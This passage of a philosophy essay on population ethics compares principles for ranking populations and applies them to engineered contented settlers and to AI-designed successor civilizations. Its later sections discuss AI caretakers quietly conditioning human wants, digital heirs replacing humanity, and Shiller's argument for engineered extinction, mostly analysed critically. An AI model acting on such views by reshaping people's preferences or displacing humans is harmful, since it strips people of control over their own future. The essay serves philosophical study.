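Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the principles that philosophers have proposed for ranking outcomes like these. The simplest ones use only the number of people who ever live, *n*, and their average well-being, *w*:

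- Total principle: value = *n* × *w*
- Average principle: value = *w*
- Critical-level principle: value = *n* × (*w* − *c*)

On each principle, the outcome with the higher value is better. The critical level, *c*, is the score that a new life must exceed to make the world better. When *c* is 5, the principles rank the two populations as follows.

| Principle | Measure | 100 ordinary people | 1,000 engineered people | Better outcome |
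|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Subjective | 800 | 8,000 | Engineered |
| Total | Objective | 700 | 2,000 | Engineered |
| Average | Subjective | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| Average | Objective | 7 | 2 | Ordinary |
| Critical-level | Subjective | 100 × (8 − 5) = 300 | 1,000 × (8 − 5) = 3,000 | Engineered |
| Critical-level | Objective | 100 × (7 − 5) = 200 | 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000 | Ordinary |

On the subjective measure, none of these principles ranks the ordinary people first. The average principle produces a tie, but only because the example leaves out everyone else. Greaves points out that these rankings cover everyone who is ever born. If there are also 1,000 outsiders who score 6, the overall average is about 6.2 with the ordinary people and 7 with the engineered people, so the engineered people rank higher. If the outsiders score 9, the ordinary people rank higher, because there are fewer of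 them to lower the average. It seems odd for the choice between two remote settlements to depend on how well strangers are doing.

A subjectivist could rank the ordinary people first by raising the critical level above 8. But then adding either population would make the world worse, and the ordinary people would rank first only because there are fewer of them.

### Why contentment is cheap to multiply

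The total principle ranks the engineered population first even on an objective theory of well-being, so someone who accepts the principle cannot object to engineered contentment just by adopting such a theory. An engineered person's life contains less than a third as much objective good as an ordinary person's, but the engineered population has the larger total, 2,000 to 700.

When resources are fixed, total well-being depends on how much each unit of resources produces. An ordinary person yields 0.7 per unit and an engineered person yields 2. To reverse the ranking, an objective theorist would have to score the engineered life below 0.7, a tenth of the ordinary life's score. Even then, the designer could make people who each needed a tenth of a unit and scored 0.5. She could make 10,000 of them, for a total of 5,000. By the total principle, she improves the outcome whenever she reduces the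 resources a person needs by a larger proportion than she reduces the quality of that person's life.

This example is a small step toward the Repugnant Conclusion, which the total principle implies. According to *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), Parfit first stated it as the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. Parfit called the larger population Z and compared it to a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together hold more than a few full bottles.

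Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, described the people in Z as never suffering and having nothing but "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland background music). He didn't think we could ever produce such a population. Each person needs many resources just to make her life worth living, and those resources add nothing to total well-being. Suppose an ordinary person uses six of her ten units this way. Then 1,000 units could bring at most 166 ordinary people to the point where their lives are worth living, and total well-being would be close to zero. A planner who accepts the total principle would do much better to create 100 people and give them ten units each.

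Someone who can choose what people want could make people who are content on one unit of resources, and so spread the budget much more thinly while their lives remain worth living. Parfit thought the truth of the total principle didn't depend on what we can bring about in practice, and he imagined Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, only to test it. But engineered contentment makes Z look more like something a designer might attempt.

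In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit decided that "muzak and potatoes" was too simple a description of life in Z. People like us who had lost nearly everything might still compose long poems or think about intellectual problems, and some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement. Others would find such a life worse than nothing. He therefore asked readers to imagine that the people in Z are "psychologically much simpler than us". The founders made the settlers simpler by leaving out curiosity, though not as simple as the people in Z.

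However, only someone with an objective theory of well-being can think the engineered people resemble the population of Z. A subjectivist assigns each of them a well-being of 8, the same as an ordinary person, so for her the total principle implies only that more lives of the same quality are better. If she still dislikes the result, she has reason to question her measure of well-being as well as the total principle.

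Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and others suggest that it only seems repugnant because we can't imagine very large numbers. Parfit agreed that people often misjudge large numbers, such as when they underestimate what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But he thought we could understand the claim that no number of drab lives would be enough. The 1,000-unit example makes the objection easier to test, since most people can imagine a village of a thousand. Anyone who still prefers the 100 ordinary people can't be doing so because they misjudge large numbers.

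### The cost of the average and critical-level principles

On the objective measure, the average and critical-level principles rank the ordinary people first, as a critic of the founders would want. But both principles have other implications that are harder to accept than founding a village of contented people.

Suppose the 100 ordinary people already exist, and we can add 1,000 engineered people on a distant island. Many people find it hard to believe that this would make things worse, since the newcomers would be glad to be alive and nobody else would be worse off. Greaves uses the name Mere Addition Principle for the claim that it would not make things worse. The average and critical-level principles both imply that it would, because the average falls from 7 to about 2.5 and the critical-level value falls from 200 to −2,800.

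Suppose we could instead add ten people whose lives are full of suffering and score −20. The average would then fall only to about 4.5, and the critical-level value to −50. Both principles therefore imply that adding ten tormented people would be better than adding a thousand contented ones. Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair to people who would regret the lives in question, but he could not see how a critical-level principle with this implication could be true.

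We could avoid the Sadistic Conclusion by treating lives between zero and the critical level, including those of the engineered people, as neither good nor bad for the world. But then if a designer could choose between creating people who score 4 and people who score 1, it would not matter which she chose, because both scores fall in the neutral range. Parfit called a similar implication the Callous Conclusion. This implication seems especially awkward for a critic of the founders, who presumably thinks it matters how much a designer leaves out.

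We can also change the critical level, and in our example any level above about 1.4 ranks the ordinary people first on the objective measure. But if the level is low, many barely acceptable lives can still outweigh a few very good ones, and if it is high, the principle implies that many decent lives make the world worse. Greaves describes this as a dilemma for anyone who accepts a critical level. Even with a level of 5, a little over 2,000 people engineered to score 5.1 would outrank the 100 ordinary people.

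Variable-value principles are a compromise in which each additional life counts for less as the population grows. One version multiplies the average by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly toward a limit, so it behaves much like the total principle for small populations and like the average principle for large ones. On the subjective measure, the engineered people still rank first, since they have the same average and there are more of them. On the objective measure, they rank first only if the function gives 1,000 people more than 3.5 times the weight it gives 100. Greaves points out that this version also has the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit objected that diminishing value can't plausibly apply to suffering, which doesn't matter less when more people suffer.

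People who reject all these principles still face an argument for large populations with a lower quality of life. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox begins with a group of very well-off people and adds a separate group whose lives are worse but still worth living. Everyone's life then becomes equally good, at a level above the average of the two groups but below the first group's original level. Most people believe that the addition makes things no worse and that the equalizing makes things better. Those beliefs imply that the larger, equal population is no worse than the original group, but most people believe it is worse.

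We can run this argument with the objective scores, starting with 100 ordinary people at 7 and adding 1,000 engineered people at 2. If all 1,100 people scored 3 instead, the total would rise from 2,700 to 3,300 and everyone would be equally well off, so it seems hard to deny that this would be an improvement. But then 1,100 people at 3 would be no worse than 100 people at 7.

Engineered people complicate the second step because they may be unable to benefit from the resources that the ordinary people give up. A settler, for example, would gain little from a library. The only way to get a better life in her place may be to create someone else with a slightly richer design. The populations would still be the same size, so under Q, as Lillehammer reads it, we should choose the one with more benefit. Fixing the settlers' wants therefore prevents an ordinary transfer between people but doesn't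 remove the paradox.

### The best things in life

Parfit thought it was hard to accept that Z would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, because each person in Z has a life barely worth living and most of the best things in life have disappeared. He thought the conclusion would be less repugnant, though still hard to believe, if everyone in Z had one of the best experiences or activities once in her life, and muzak and potatoes the rest of the time.

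This led him to consider perfectionism, the view that losing one of the best things in life can make an outcome worse even if people gain a great deal overall. He had in mind the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. A perfectionist can refuse to give up Mozart's music for any number of additional people who enjoy muzak.

A perfectionist can claim that no number of mildly satisfied people would be as good as a population with extremely good lives. A choice about one's own life makes this more plausible. Parfit imagined choosing between a hundred years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, and an endless life of muzak and potatoes, the Drab Eternity. Each day of the endless life would be worth a little, so if we simply add up the days, it must eventually be worth more than the century. Parfit still thought the century would give him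 a better life, because no amount of mild satisfaction could be as good for him.

The argument depends on an objective theory of well-being. A subjectivist can agree that Parfit should choose the century, because he wants it, but has no reason to think that people who want the endless life should choose the century too. If every settler prefers a small room to all of European music, only someone who thinks music is better than the settlers realize can say that the settlement has lost one of the best things in life.

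Perfectionism also raises difficulties for objective theorists. It could imply that preserving great art matters more than preventing great suffering, a conclusion Parfit rejected. He could set this objection aside because nobody in the populations he compared would suffer greatly. That is harder here, because some of the 100 ordinary people probably will suffer greatly and the engineered people won't. A perfectionist who agrees that relieving severe suffering can matter more than preserving the best things in life has to say how much of the ordinary people's suffering she would accept to keep their music.

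The best things are also linked to lesser ones by small steps. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If a great many people who enjoy Haydn can outweigh a few who enjoy Mozart, the same reasoning seems to apply at every later step. A designer could follow it by making people who are slightly less curious than ordinary people and slightly cheaper to support, then a larger number who are slightly less curious again, until she reached the settlers.

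Parfit later tried to answer this argument by claiming that very different goods are only imprecisely comparable. Suppose you could become a fairly successful writer, a slightly more successful writer or a doctor. Perhaps becoming a doctor would be no worse than becoming the more successful writer, and becoming the less successful writer would be no worse than becoming a doctor. Yet becoming the less successful writer would plainly be worse than becoming the more successful one. So a series of changes can lead to a worse outcome even though no single change was for the worse.

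If the same is true of populations, the designer can't assume that each of her small changes is an improvement. Some changes may produce a population that is neither better nor worse than the one before it, and the settlement can still be worse than the population she started with. I think this is the best reply to the argument. But it doesn't establish where in the series the settlement falls, and a defender of the founders might claim that the settlement and the ordinary population are imprecisely equal. Parfit would also have regarded scores such as 7 and 2 as much too precise, which is a reason not to rely on a small difference in the table.

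A designer could also easily satisfy perfectionism without improving the settlers' lives. She could spend 100 units on ten ordinary people who compose and play great music, and the other 900 on engineered people. If ten people were enough to sustain the music, none of the best things would be missing, although the 900 engineered people still wouldn't care about them. Parfit's later view avoids this problem because it compares whole lives and holds that enough high-quality lives are better than any number of much poorer ones. However, it leaves open how many are enough, and a hundred may be too few.

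Parfit admitted that perfectionism sometimes seemed to him "crazy", but he took it seriously because he saw no better way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A critic of the settlement may need it less, since she can reject the total principle without believing that the best things outrank everything else. But she will still need to explain why no number of small rooms can make up for one concert hall.

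### Views that keep both kinds of reason

Pluralists think that more than one kind of value makes outcomes better or worse. The philosopher Larry Temkin, for instance, counts total well-being, equality, fairness, human flourishing and other ideals. The settlement does very well on equality, since all the settlers live in much the same way, but badly on flourishing if flourishing requires curiosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that pluralists haven't explained how to balance such values, so we can't tell what their theories imply.

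Parfit's Wide Dual Principle is a pluralist version of the wide person-affecting principle. Under it, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit compared one million people at level 1,000 with one hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population gets about a hundred times as much benefit in total, but each person gets about a thousandth as much, and he thought the smaller population was better.

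On the subjective measure, the Wide Dual Principle ranks the engineered people first, because they benefit as much individually as the ordinary people and there are ten times as many of them. On the objective measure, each ordinary person gets 3.5 times as much benefit as an engineered person, but the engineered people together get nearly three times as much as the ordinary people. Parfit says that a much greater benefit per person outweighs a slightly greater total benefit, and vice versa, but this doesn't settle a case where the two advantages are nearly equal. He thought benefits to each person usually mattered more, which would favor the ordinary people. But that is an opinion about weights, and the encyclopedia objects that we have no way to test such opinions.

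Other pluralists combine impersonal reasons with reasons to care about particular people. Jeff McMahan considers a couple who could have a third child with a very happy life, but only by imposing significant burdens on their two existing children. The third child's happiness gives them an impersonal reason to have her, and the burdens give them a personal reason not to. This can explain why the founders shouldn't impoverish their neighbors to create more settlers, however contented, but it doesn't help when the neighbors lose nothing.

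According to Lillehammer, McMahan has also suggested dividing cases between the two kinds of reason. If there is already an individual whom we could harm or benefit, only her interests and rights matter. Otherwise, we should use an impersonal principle such as Q. So if the founders edit an embryo that would have become one of the settlers anyway, we ask only whether they harmed that settler. If they select a different embryo, we ask whether they could have created somebody with a better life. Oddly, we would then have to judge two identical settlements by different standards. Lillehammer objects that McMahan gives no reason why impersonal considerations should stop mattering as soon as there is someone to harm.

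A pluralist can avoid the sharp division by allowing both kinds of reason to apply to every case. She can then say that editing is worse than selection because it harms someone as well as producing a worse population. But on a subjective measure of well-being, editing may harm nobody and the population may be no worse, in which case neither kind of reason gives her an objection.

### Reasons that concern the settlers themselves

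Many people's main complaint about impersonal principles is that they are concerned with the wrong people. Q implies that the founders should have created other people, but it doesn't identify anything the founders owe to the settlers. The objection to the founders' choice rests on the better lives that a million people who never existed would have had.

Q also implies no objection to founders who, like Parfit's Sarah, could not have created better-off people instead. Yet their settlers would have the same lives as settlers whose founders did have that option. If a settler had a claim against her founders because of what they did to her, it is hard to see why that claim should depend on whether they could have created someone else. So whatever makes it wrong to ignore Q, doing so doesn't seem to wrong the settlers.

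Parfit accepted this consequence. If a girl has a son at fourteen instead of waiting, Q implies that it would have been better if he had never existed and she had had a different child later. Parfit thought that if he were the son, he could accept this, because it doesn't mean that his existence is bad or that his mother ought to regret having him. A settler could accept the same claim about herself for the same reason, though it might puzzle her that it would have been better if a more restless person had existed instead.

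Other philosophers think this shows that impersonal reasons aren't enough to make an act wrong. They may accept what Parfit calls the No Complainants Claim, that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone. This is less restrictive than premise 4, because it allows that we can wrong people without making them worse off. Parfit took this claim seriously but replied that morality is not only about avoiding complaints. We can also give people reasons to be grateful, which we can do only by doing something good for them. So it would be a mistake to ignore the people whom the founders might have benefited more.

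The reply gives a better reason to create people with ordinary wants than to condemn the settlement. The settlers also have reason to be grateful, at least if a life worth living is a benefit. To say that other people would have had more reason to be grateful, we again need a theory of well-being on which their lives would have been better than the settlers' lives.

Lillehammer thinks impersonal principles leave out reasons that come from a person's particular relationships and projects. He describes a painter who makes his friend a competent imitation of Canaletto, although he could have painted a better picture in his own surrealist style. Nobody is entitled to complain that the friend should have received the better picture. Lillehammer also describes Eric, a happy pedigree puppy who would do badly in the wild. The breeders could have produced a hardier dog, but he thinks what matters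 is whether Eric can live well in the home he will actually have, and why the breeders wanted a dog like him.

By that standard, the settlers are in a good position, because the founders suited them to the place where they would live. But a parent's or friend's reasons may not apply to people who create a million strangers to save money. Lillehammer himself thinks the case for impartial standards is strong when a whole population decides what to do about future generations, and the founders' choice seems more like that than like choosing a gift.

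Personal reasons matter more once the settlers exist. Suppose the founders realize they should have made people with ordinary wants, and consider letting the settlers die out early so that such people can replace them. If the replacements would have much better lives, an impersonal principle might rank that outcome higher. Parfit discusses a similar conflict on a smaller scale. In one outcome, Jack lives to 70 and Jane to 80. In the other, Jack lives to 71 and Sally, who exists instead of Jane, lives to 60. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better. But if Jack is now 70 and about to die, and Jane and Sally don't yet exist, he finds it plausible that we ought to give Jack his extra year.

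Parfit explains this by separating the goodness of outcomes from the rightness of acts. The fact that Jack is already alive doesn't make his extra year more valuable to the world, but we may owe him that year. Similarly, the founders may think they created the worse population and still owe the settlers food, rooms and companions for as long as the settlers live. That obligation doesn't depend on whether an objective or a subjective measure is correct, since the settlers want to go on living and would lose something on either measure if the founders stopped providing for them.

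## Judging a successor civilization designed by AI

The settlement's founders had an empty place to fill, so nobody else lost anything when they chose contented people. That assumption, premise 5, is much harder to grant when designed beings take over a world where people already live. A successor civilization is one of designed beings that replaces or outgrows present humanity. AI systems might act as its caretakers, running human affairs and gradually shaping what later inhabitants, human or digital, want. Or they might be humanity's heirs and become the later inhabitants themselves.

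### Caretakers and heirs

Suppose AI caretakers run a society's schools, clinics and entertainment, and make each generation a little easier to satisfy. Premise 1 holds if they do this by choosing embryos, but it seems to fail if they use bedtime stories and mild drugs, because the same children could have grown up restless. Over centuries, however, even that policy would affect who meets whom, as resource depletion does, and after enough generations nobody alive would have existed without it.

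A placid woman born two hundred years into the policy would have grown up curious if the caretakers had dropped it when she was a baby. If they had never adopted it, her ancestors would have had children with other people, and she would not exist. Premise 1 is therefore true of the policy but false of what the caretakers did to her in the nursery. They can't excuse that treatment by saying she owes her existence to the policy, because they could have left her alone once she was born.

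For AI successors, premise 1 depends on whether training replaced wants they already had. Premise 2 also becomes doubtful, because machines might behave as if they were delighted and feel nothing. This doubt doesn't arise for the settlers. If well-being requires experience, the lives of such machines would not be worth living, because nothing would be good or bad for them.

The part of premise 4 about acts also needs somebody who acts. If AI caretakers can't do wrong, any more than natural selection can, we have to look at the people who put them in charge. Never having chosen anybody's wants is a poor excuse if those people could foresee what the caretakers would do, since someone who leaves a child with a careless babysitter is also to blame for what happens.

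### Minds that are easy to please

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how easily a designer could satisfy a digital mind, meaning one that runs on computer hardware. The designer could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. A desire theorist may not need to know whether such a mind is conscious, because on one common account we can attribute preferences to anything if doing so helps explain its goal-directed behavior.

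Some theories of well-being might exclude unreasonable preferences, like the grass counter's, or count a preference only if its owner wants to have it. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet these requirements too. Humans want love, knowledge and achievement, and hardly anyone calls those wants unreasonable. A designer could give digital minds equally strong wants for close equivalents in virtual reality, where they would be easy to supply.

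Digital minds are a harder case for an objective theorist than the settlers, who plainly lack knowledge and achievement. A digital mind might have deep friendships and carry out difficult projects, and still need very few resources to be satisfied. An objective theorist who calls such a life poor would have to find something wrong with virtual friendships and projects, or with the way the designer produced the taste for them.

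Shulman and Bostrom use the name "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than any human can. Giving a being wants that take few resources to satisfy is one of nine ways they list to design one. In one illustration, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. In the 1,000-unit example, ordinary people needed only ten times as many resources as the engineered people. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to transfer everything to such minds once they exist, and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful.

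A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two ways in which digital minds might outweigh us. One mind might benefit more from resources than any human could, or a great many minds might together outweigh us. The distinction matters for contented minds. A mind that wants only fourteen stars already has what it wants, so on a desire theory more resources would not benefit it, and it would have hardly any claim against us. The threat to humans would come from the total principle, on which it would always be better to use our resources to make more such minds.

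Shulman and Bostrom consider a person-affecting theorist who follows the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". She has no duty to create digital minds, and she has a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. But Shulman and Bostrom note that if the harm would fall only on some future generation of humans, and creating the minds would change which humans belong to it, those humans would have no complaint. A strict person-affecting theorist could therefore object to AI heirs that pushed humanity aside in ten years, but not to a plan that did so over three centuries. She could object only to later acts within that plan, such as taking a farm from a family that already lives there.

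Shulman and Bostrom would rather avoid the conflict. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By the total principle, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that humans might also find it at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous. The 90% estimate depends on that growth in wealth, and people who care about humanity's place in the world as well as its comfort might put the figure lower.

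### Building in consent

The split would last only if the digital minds kept to it after they vastly outnumbered us. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider designing minds that want to protect the human share and that uphold the split when they design later generations. They ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer the minds' preferences "so as to ensure their consent".

Shulman and Bostrom test this by asking how we would feel about doing the same to children. Parents routinely teach children to respect their elders and institutions, but many people would be uneasy about editing eggs and sperm to produce that respect, because the method bypasses the child's own mind. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ in two ways. First, human reproduction has a default that parents can leave alone, but a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, so she may as well choose ones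 with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered one, leaving her guilty or thwarted, while a designer could make a digital mind more unified or add the new preference with a "light touch".

The point about defaults shows that a programmer can't avoid choosing, but not that she must choose firmly. She could give a mind a mild preference for protecting humans that it might later drop, as parents do when they teach by example. The point about unity answers the worry that a designed mind will suffer from inner conflict, but a perfectly unified mind, like a settler's, has no part that could object.

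### Making way for better lives

Shulman and Bostrom look for a way to keep humans, but Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should engineer our own extinction once we can make artificial beings to replace us. He assumes that we will be able to make conscious artificial beings with any traits we like, and without the cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and bodily decline that spoil human lives. Such beings could live much better than we do while using fewer resources, and our extinction would leave them the resources we now use.

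He doesn't propose forcing anyone. People could have fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves would be a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do.

Shiller's argument relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should make future people's lives much better if the sacrifice for us would be fairly small, even when doing so changes who those people are. He supports it by noting that most people already accept that we shouldn't ruin the climate for a comparatively small gain, even though the people who suffer will owe their existence to our choice. If our choices determine who will exist, we can hardly ever raise or lower a particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between a group with more well-being and a different group with less.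 Shiller thinks a duty not to choose the group with less is then also a duty to choose the group with more, even if avoiding harm and providing benefits seem to be different in other cases.

One could reply that history has a default course, and that we have a duty not to change it for the worse but no duty to change it for the better. Shiller answers in a footnote that when the future depends so heavily on what we do, it has no clear default course. This answer seems right for a programmer deciding what a machine will want, but less convincing for humanity as a whole, which will go on having children unless people decide to stop.

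Shiller's argument also depends on what counts as a better life. On a simple subjectivist view, contented beings that need few resources would qualify, and he would be recommending that we give way to something like the settlers. But the artificial beings he evidently has in mind can fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate the beauty of theorems. Replying to the objection that imperfections make human life worth living, he grants that people who got whatever they wanted whenever they wanted it might be happy but live meaningless lives. He would therefore give the successors limitations, though he says it would be surprising if evolution had given us the best possible set.

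Shiller considers two other objections. One is that we might improve human beings instead of replacing them. He expects that to be harder than starting afresh, and notes that improved humans would still need farmland. The other is that we might value humanity as part of the world's diversity. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical artificial creatures filled the Earth, however good their lives, but he thinks designers could make successors more varied than humans are and keep a few small human communities. A population of settlers would do badly by this standard, since the founders made them all want the same things.

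Eric Dietrich takes a view similar to Shiller's in an article in Philosophy Now's *Human Futures* issue, arguing that we should phase ourselves out after replacing ourselves with highly moral robots that embody the best parts of human nature. By contrast, the philosopher Nicholas Agar, cited by Shulman and Bostrom, argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason of their own to oppose creating "posthumans" whose claims would outweigh ours. The reason applies to us as humans, so an impartial observer might not share it.

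Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias like attachment to one's own race or sex. The comparison is apt if we treat an artificial person worse because she isn't human. It fits less well when a couple want a child of their own or a poet hopes that somebody will still speak her language, since they can hope for these things without thinking that anyone else's life matters less. Giving up such hopes is part of the sacrifice we have to weigh under Shiller's principle, and that sacrifice may not be small.

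### What unanimous approval shows

Suppose ten billion digital minds have replaced humanity. When asked, they all say that their civilization is excellent, that they are glad to have the wants they have, and that they would design their descendants the same way, and none of them has ever dissented.

We would first have to check whether the answers are sincere. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) describes a company that builds digital assistants that want rest and recreation as much as humans do. To make them more productive, the company designs them to express satisfaction at the prospect of a 168-hour working week and to dismiss the suggestion of a weekend off. The assistants are miserable, but they would all report being happy. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that we can't train animals to report happiness while they suffer, except perhaps some that can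 learn words or signs. We may be able to train machines to do this, so we would need other evidence, perhaps from how the minds work internally.

If the members' approval of their civilization is sincere, it is evidence that they aren't frustrated, that nobody has to force them to obey, and that the majority isn't drowning out an unhappy minority. Few human societies meet all three conditions. But the approval isn't good evidence that the civilization is well designed in any sense beyond satisfying its members.

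*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) gives the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, but it leaves the person with no reason to hold it, because the pill would have had the same effect wherever baobabs grow. The heirs' approval of their civilization is similar if their designers built it in. They would approve whether or not the civilization was good, because they judge it by values the designers gave them.

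Suppose that before hearing from its members, we think the civilization has a 30% chance of being good by some standard that doesn't depend on their approval. How much their approval should change this estimate depends on how much more likely they would be to approve in a good civilization than in a poor one. The figures below are only illustrations.

| How the designers treated approval | Chance that all approve if the civilization is good | Chance that all approve if it is poor | Our estimate that it is good, after hearing the approval |
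|---|---|---|---|
| Built it in | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Encouraged it, but left some room for doubt | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Left it open | 50% | 5% | 81% |

If the AI engineered its successors to approve of their civilization, the approval of ten billion of them is no better evidence that the civilization is good than the approval of one, because all of it has the same cause. Unanimous approval should even make us suspect such engineering, since minds that form their own judgments hardly ever all agree on so large a question.

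The pill example also shows that built-in approval can't count against a designer's choice, and the same reasoning applies to our own values. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped our values regardless of whether they are correct. Restless people probably found more food and territory than placid ones, so we might admire striving whether or not it is admirable. An heir could then dismiss our disapproval of her civilization for the same reason we dismissed her approval. Philosophers disagree about how much these arguments prove, and Dale and Saad don't claim that they are sound. If the arguments undercut both sides equally, we have to judge the civilization by what its members' lives contain.

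A population's approval of its own way of life may not even show that its designers got what they wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow shaped what humans want, and writes memoirs by the humans who result. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, and find this deeply satisfying. Then a disease they have never learned to study kills most of the ants, but the humans aren't especially troubled, because they are still doing their tasks well. In the second, the humans breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies for the pleasure of killing them. Both groups would approve of how they live, though both have failed the ants that designed them.

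Conitzer asks whether anyone could usefully instruct an AI system as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Readers may feel sorry for the humans in his analogy, who are fitted to the needs of ants, but he argues "neither for nor against" the view that such beings ought to be free. We pity these humans partly because we know what humans can do otherwise. If designers built digital heirs from nothing, we would have no free version to compare them with.

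Caretakers could look for a better guide than approval by asking what people would want if they understood more. In Conitzer's last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to do this for the ants. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly, then turns to questions about quantum physics. Conitzer doubts that these questions have answers, because an ant that could understand them would no longer be much like an ant. Conitzer assumes that nobody enhances the ants. Caretakers able to redesign people could make them clever enough to answer, but the answers would then come from people the caretakers had designed.

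For some theories of ethics, though, approval is more than evidence. Dale and Saad describe constructivism, which the philosopher Sharon Street defends, as the view that moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to people's moral attitudes. If so, a civilization with different attitudes may have different moral facts. A designer could then help to make her civilization good by building people who think it is. A constructivist can still condemn that civilization from our point of view, but can't claim that the heirs have overlooked anything.

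Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes. Conitzer suggests that moral realism might make us more comfortable leaving our future to a superintelligent system, which might discover the moral truth and act on it. He also asks what we would do if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out gradually and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

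### Three objections to the same civilization

People who dislike the idea of ten billion approving heirs may mean that existing people were made worse off by being replaced, that the designers wronged the heirs, or that a better civilization was possible. These objections depend on very different views of value.

The objection that existing people lost requires the fewest assumptions. It is compatible with every premise except premise 5, so even someone who accepts the narrow person-affecting principles can make it. If the heirs take our land or food, that is a loss on any theory of well-being. It is less obvious what people lose if they live out comfortable lives but have no human descendants. A desire theorist can say that this frustrates their wish for grandchildren or for their life's work to continue. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, can count only their sadness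 about it. The heirs' approval is irrelevant to this objection, because the losers are other people. The approval of the last humans would matter, unless the AI systems had secured it by changing what those humans wanted. That would be later conditioning, which the humans could also complain about.

The objection that the designers wronged the heirs usually depends on an objective good such as autonomy or self-respect, which the heirs lack whether or not they mind. But some possible wrongs would happen after the heirs were created. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could be mature as soon as they are created, and that a company might delete each one when a newer edition appeared. Such a mind might exist for a week when it could have lived for centuries. If dying young is a serious deprivation for someone who could have lived much longer, the deleted minds had a strong claim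 to more time. A designer could make them indifferent to deletion, and a reactive desire theorist would then find no loss. A proactive theorist could still find one, because the minds would have gone on to have more satisfied desires. So someone can think that contented heirs can have a complaint about how long they live without holding an objective theory of well-being.

The objection that a better civilization was possible doesn't require a victim, but it does require a principle that compares outcomes with different people in them, such as Q or the wide person-affecting principle, and a measure on which the alternative scores higher. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, argues that a future can avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible. One section treats the value of a future as the product of several factors. Suppose a civilization scores 0.9 out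 of 1 on each of peace, health, fairness and size, but 0.1 on the range of things its members care about. Multiplying the scores gives about 0.07, or 7% of the best possible, while averaging them gives 0.74. A critic who thinks that contentment has ruined a civilization that does well in every other respect needs a method closer to multiplication.

Anyone who objects to placid heirs because richer lives were possible has also accepted most of Shiller's case, since designers might one day be able to make heirs whose lives are richer than ours. The objector could resist his conclusion by appealing to what existing people would lose, but that is a different objection, and it wouldn't count against placid heirs whom existing people were happy to welcome.

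### When each generation designs the next

A successor civilization would probably change its first design. Its members would make new members, and each time they would choose the desires of beings who would not otherwise exist.

Suppose each generation makes the next one 5% less curious, because slightly more placid people are cheaper to look after and seem happier. After twenty generations, people have about 36% of the original curiosity, and after fifty, less than 8%. No generation makes a drastic change, and each approves of its own character. The first generation might be horrified by the fiftieth, which would probably pity the first. Premises 1 and 2 can be true at every step, so the people of each generation have no more grounds for complaint than the settlers had.

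A population of contented minds could arise without anyone intending it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if companies keep producing digital minds for as long as it is profitable, competition could push the minds' wages down to what it costs to run them. Minds that wanted less would cost less to satisfy, so they would tend to replace minds that wanted more. Over time, contentment would become common, much as curiosity may have become common among humans because it was useful. The minds would still approve of themselves, but their approval would be evidence only of which minds had survived.

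The civilization could prevent the drift by requiring each generation to pass on its own values exactly. Shulman and Bostrom's arrangement for protecting humans requires roughly this, since most of the digital minds would have to keep upholding the same norms when designing their successors. But exact copying would also preserve mistakes. If the first designers left out something important, later generations would lack it too and would not see that as a loss.

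In *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017), Tim Mulgan argues that utilitarians should ask which moral code we ought to teach the next generation, a question that suits such chains especially well. He wants this approach to work for a wide range of futures, from ones broken by climate change to digital and virtual ones. Mulgan (2020) adds that utilitarians will have to think imaginatively about the nature of well-being and the value of possible future populations.

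If each generation designs the next, the code would have to include advice about what to build into the generation after next. It also matters that Mulgan writes of teaching, because pupils can reject what they are taught, and if enough do, their teachers have some reason to reconsider. A designer who fixes the next generation's values directly will never get that correction.

### Leaving room to change

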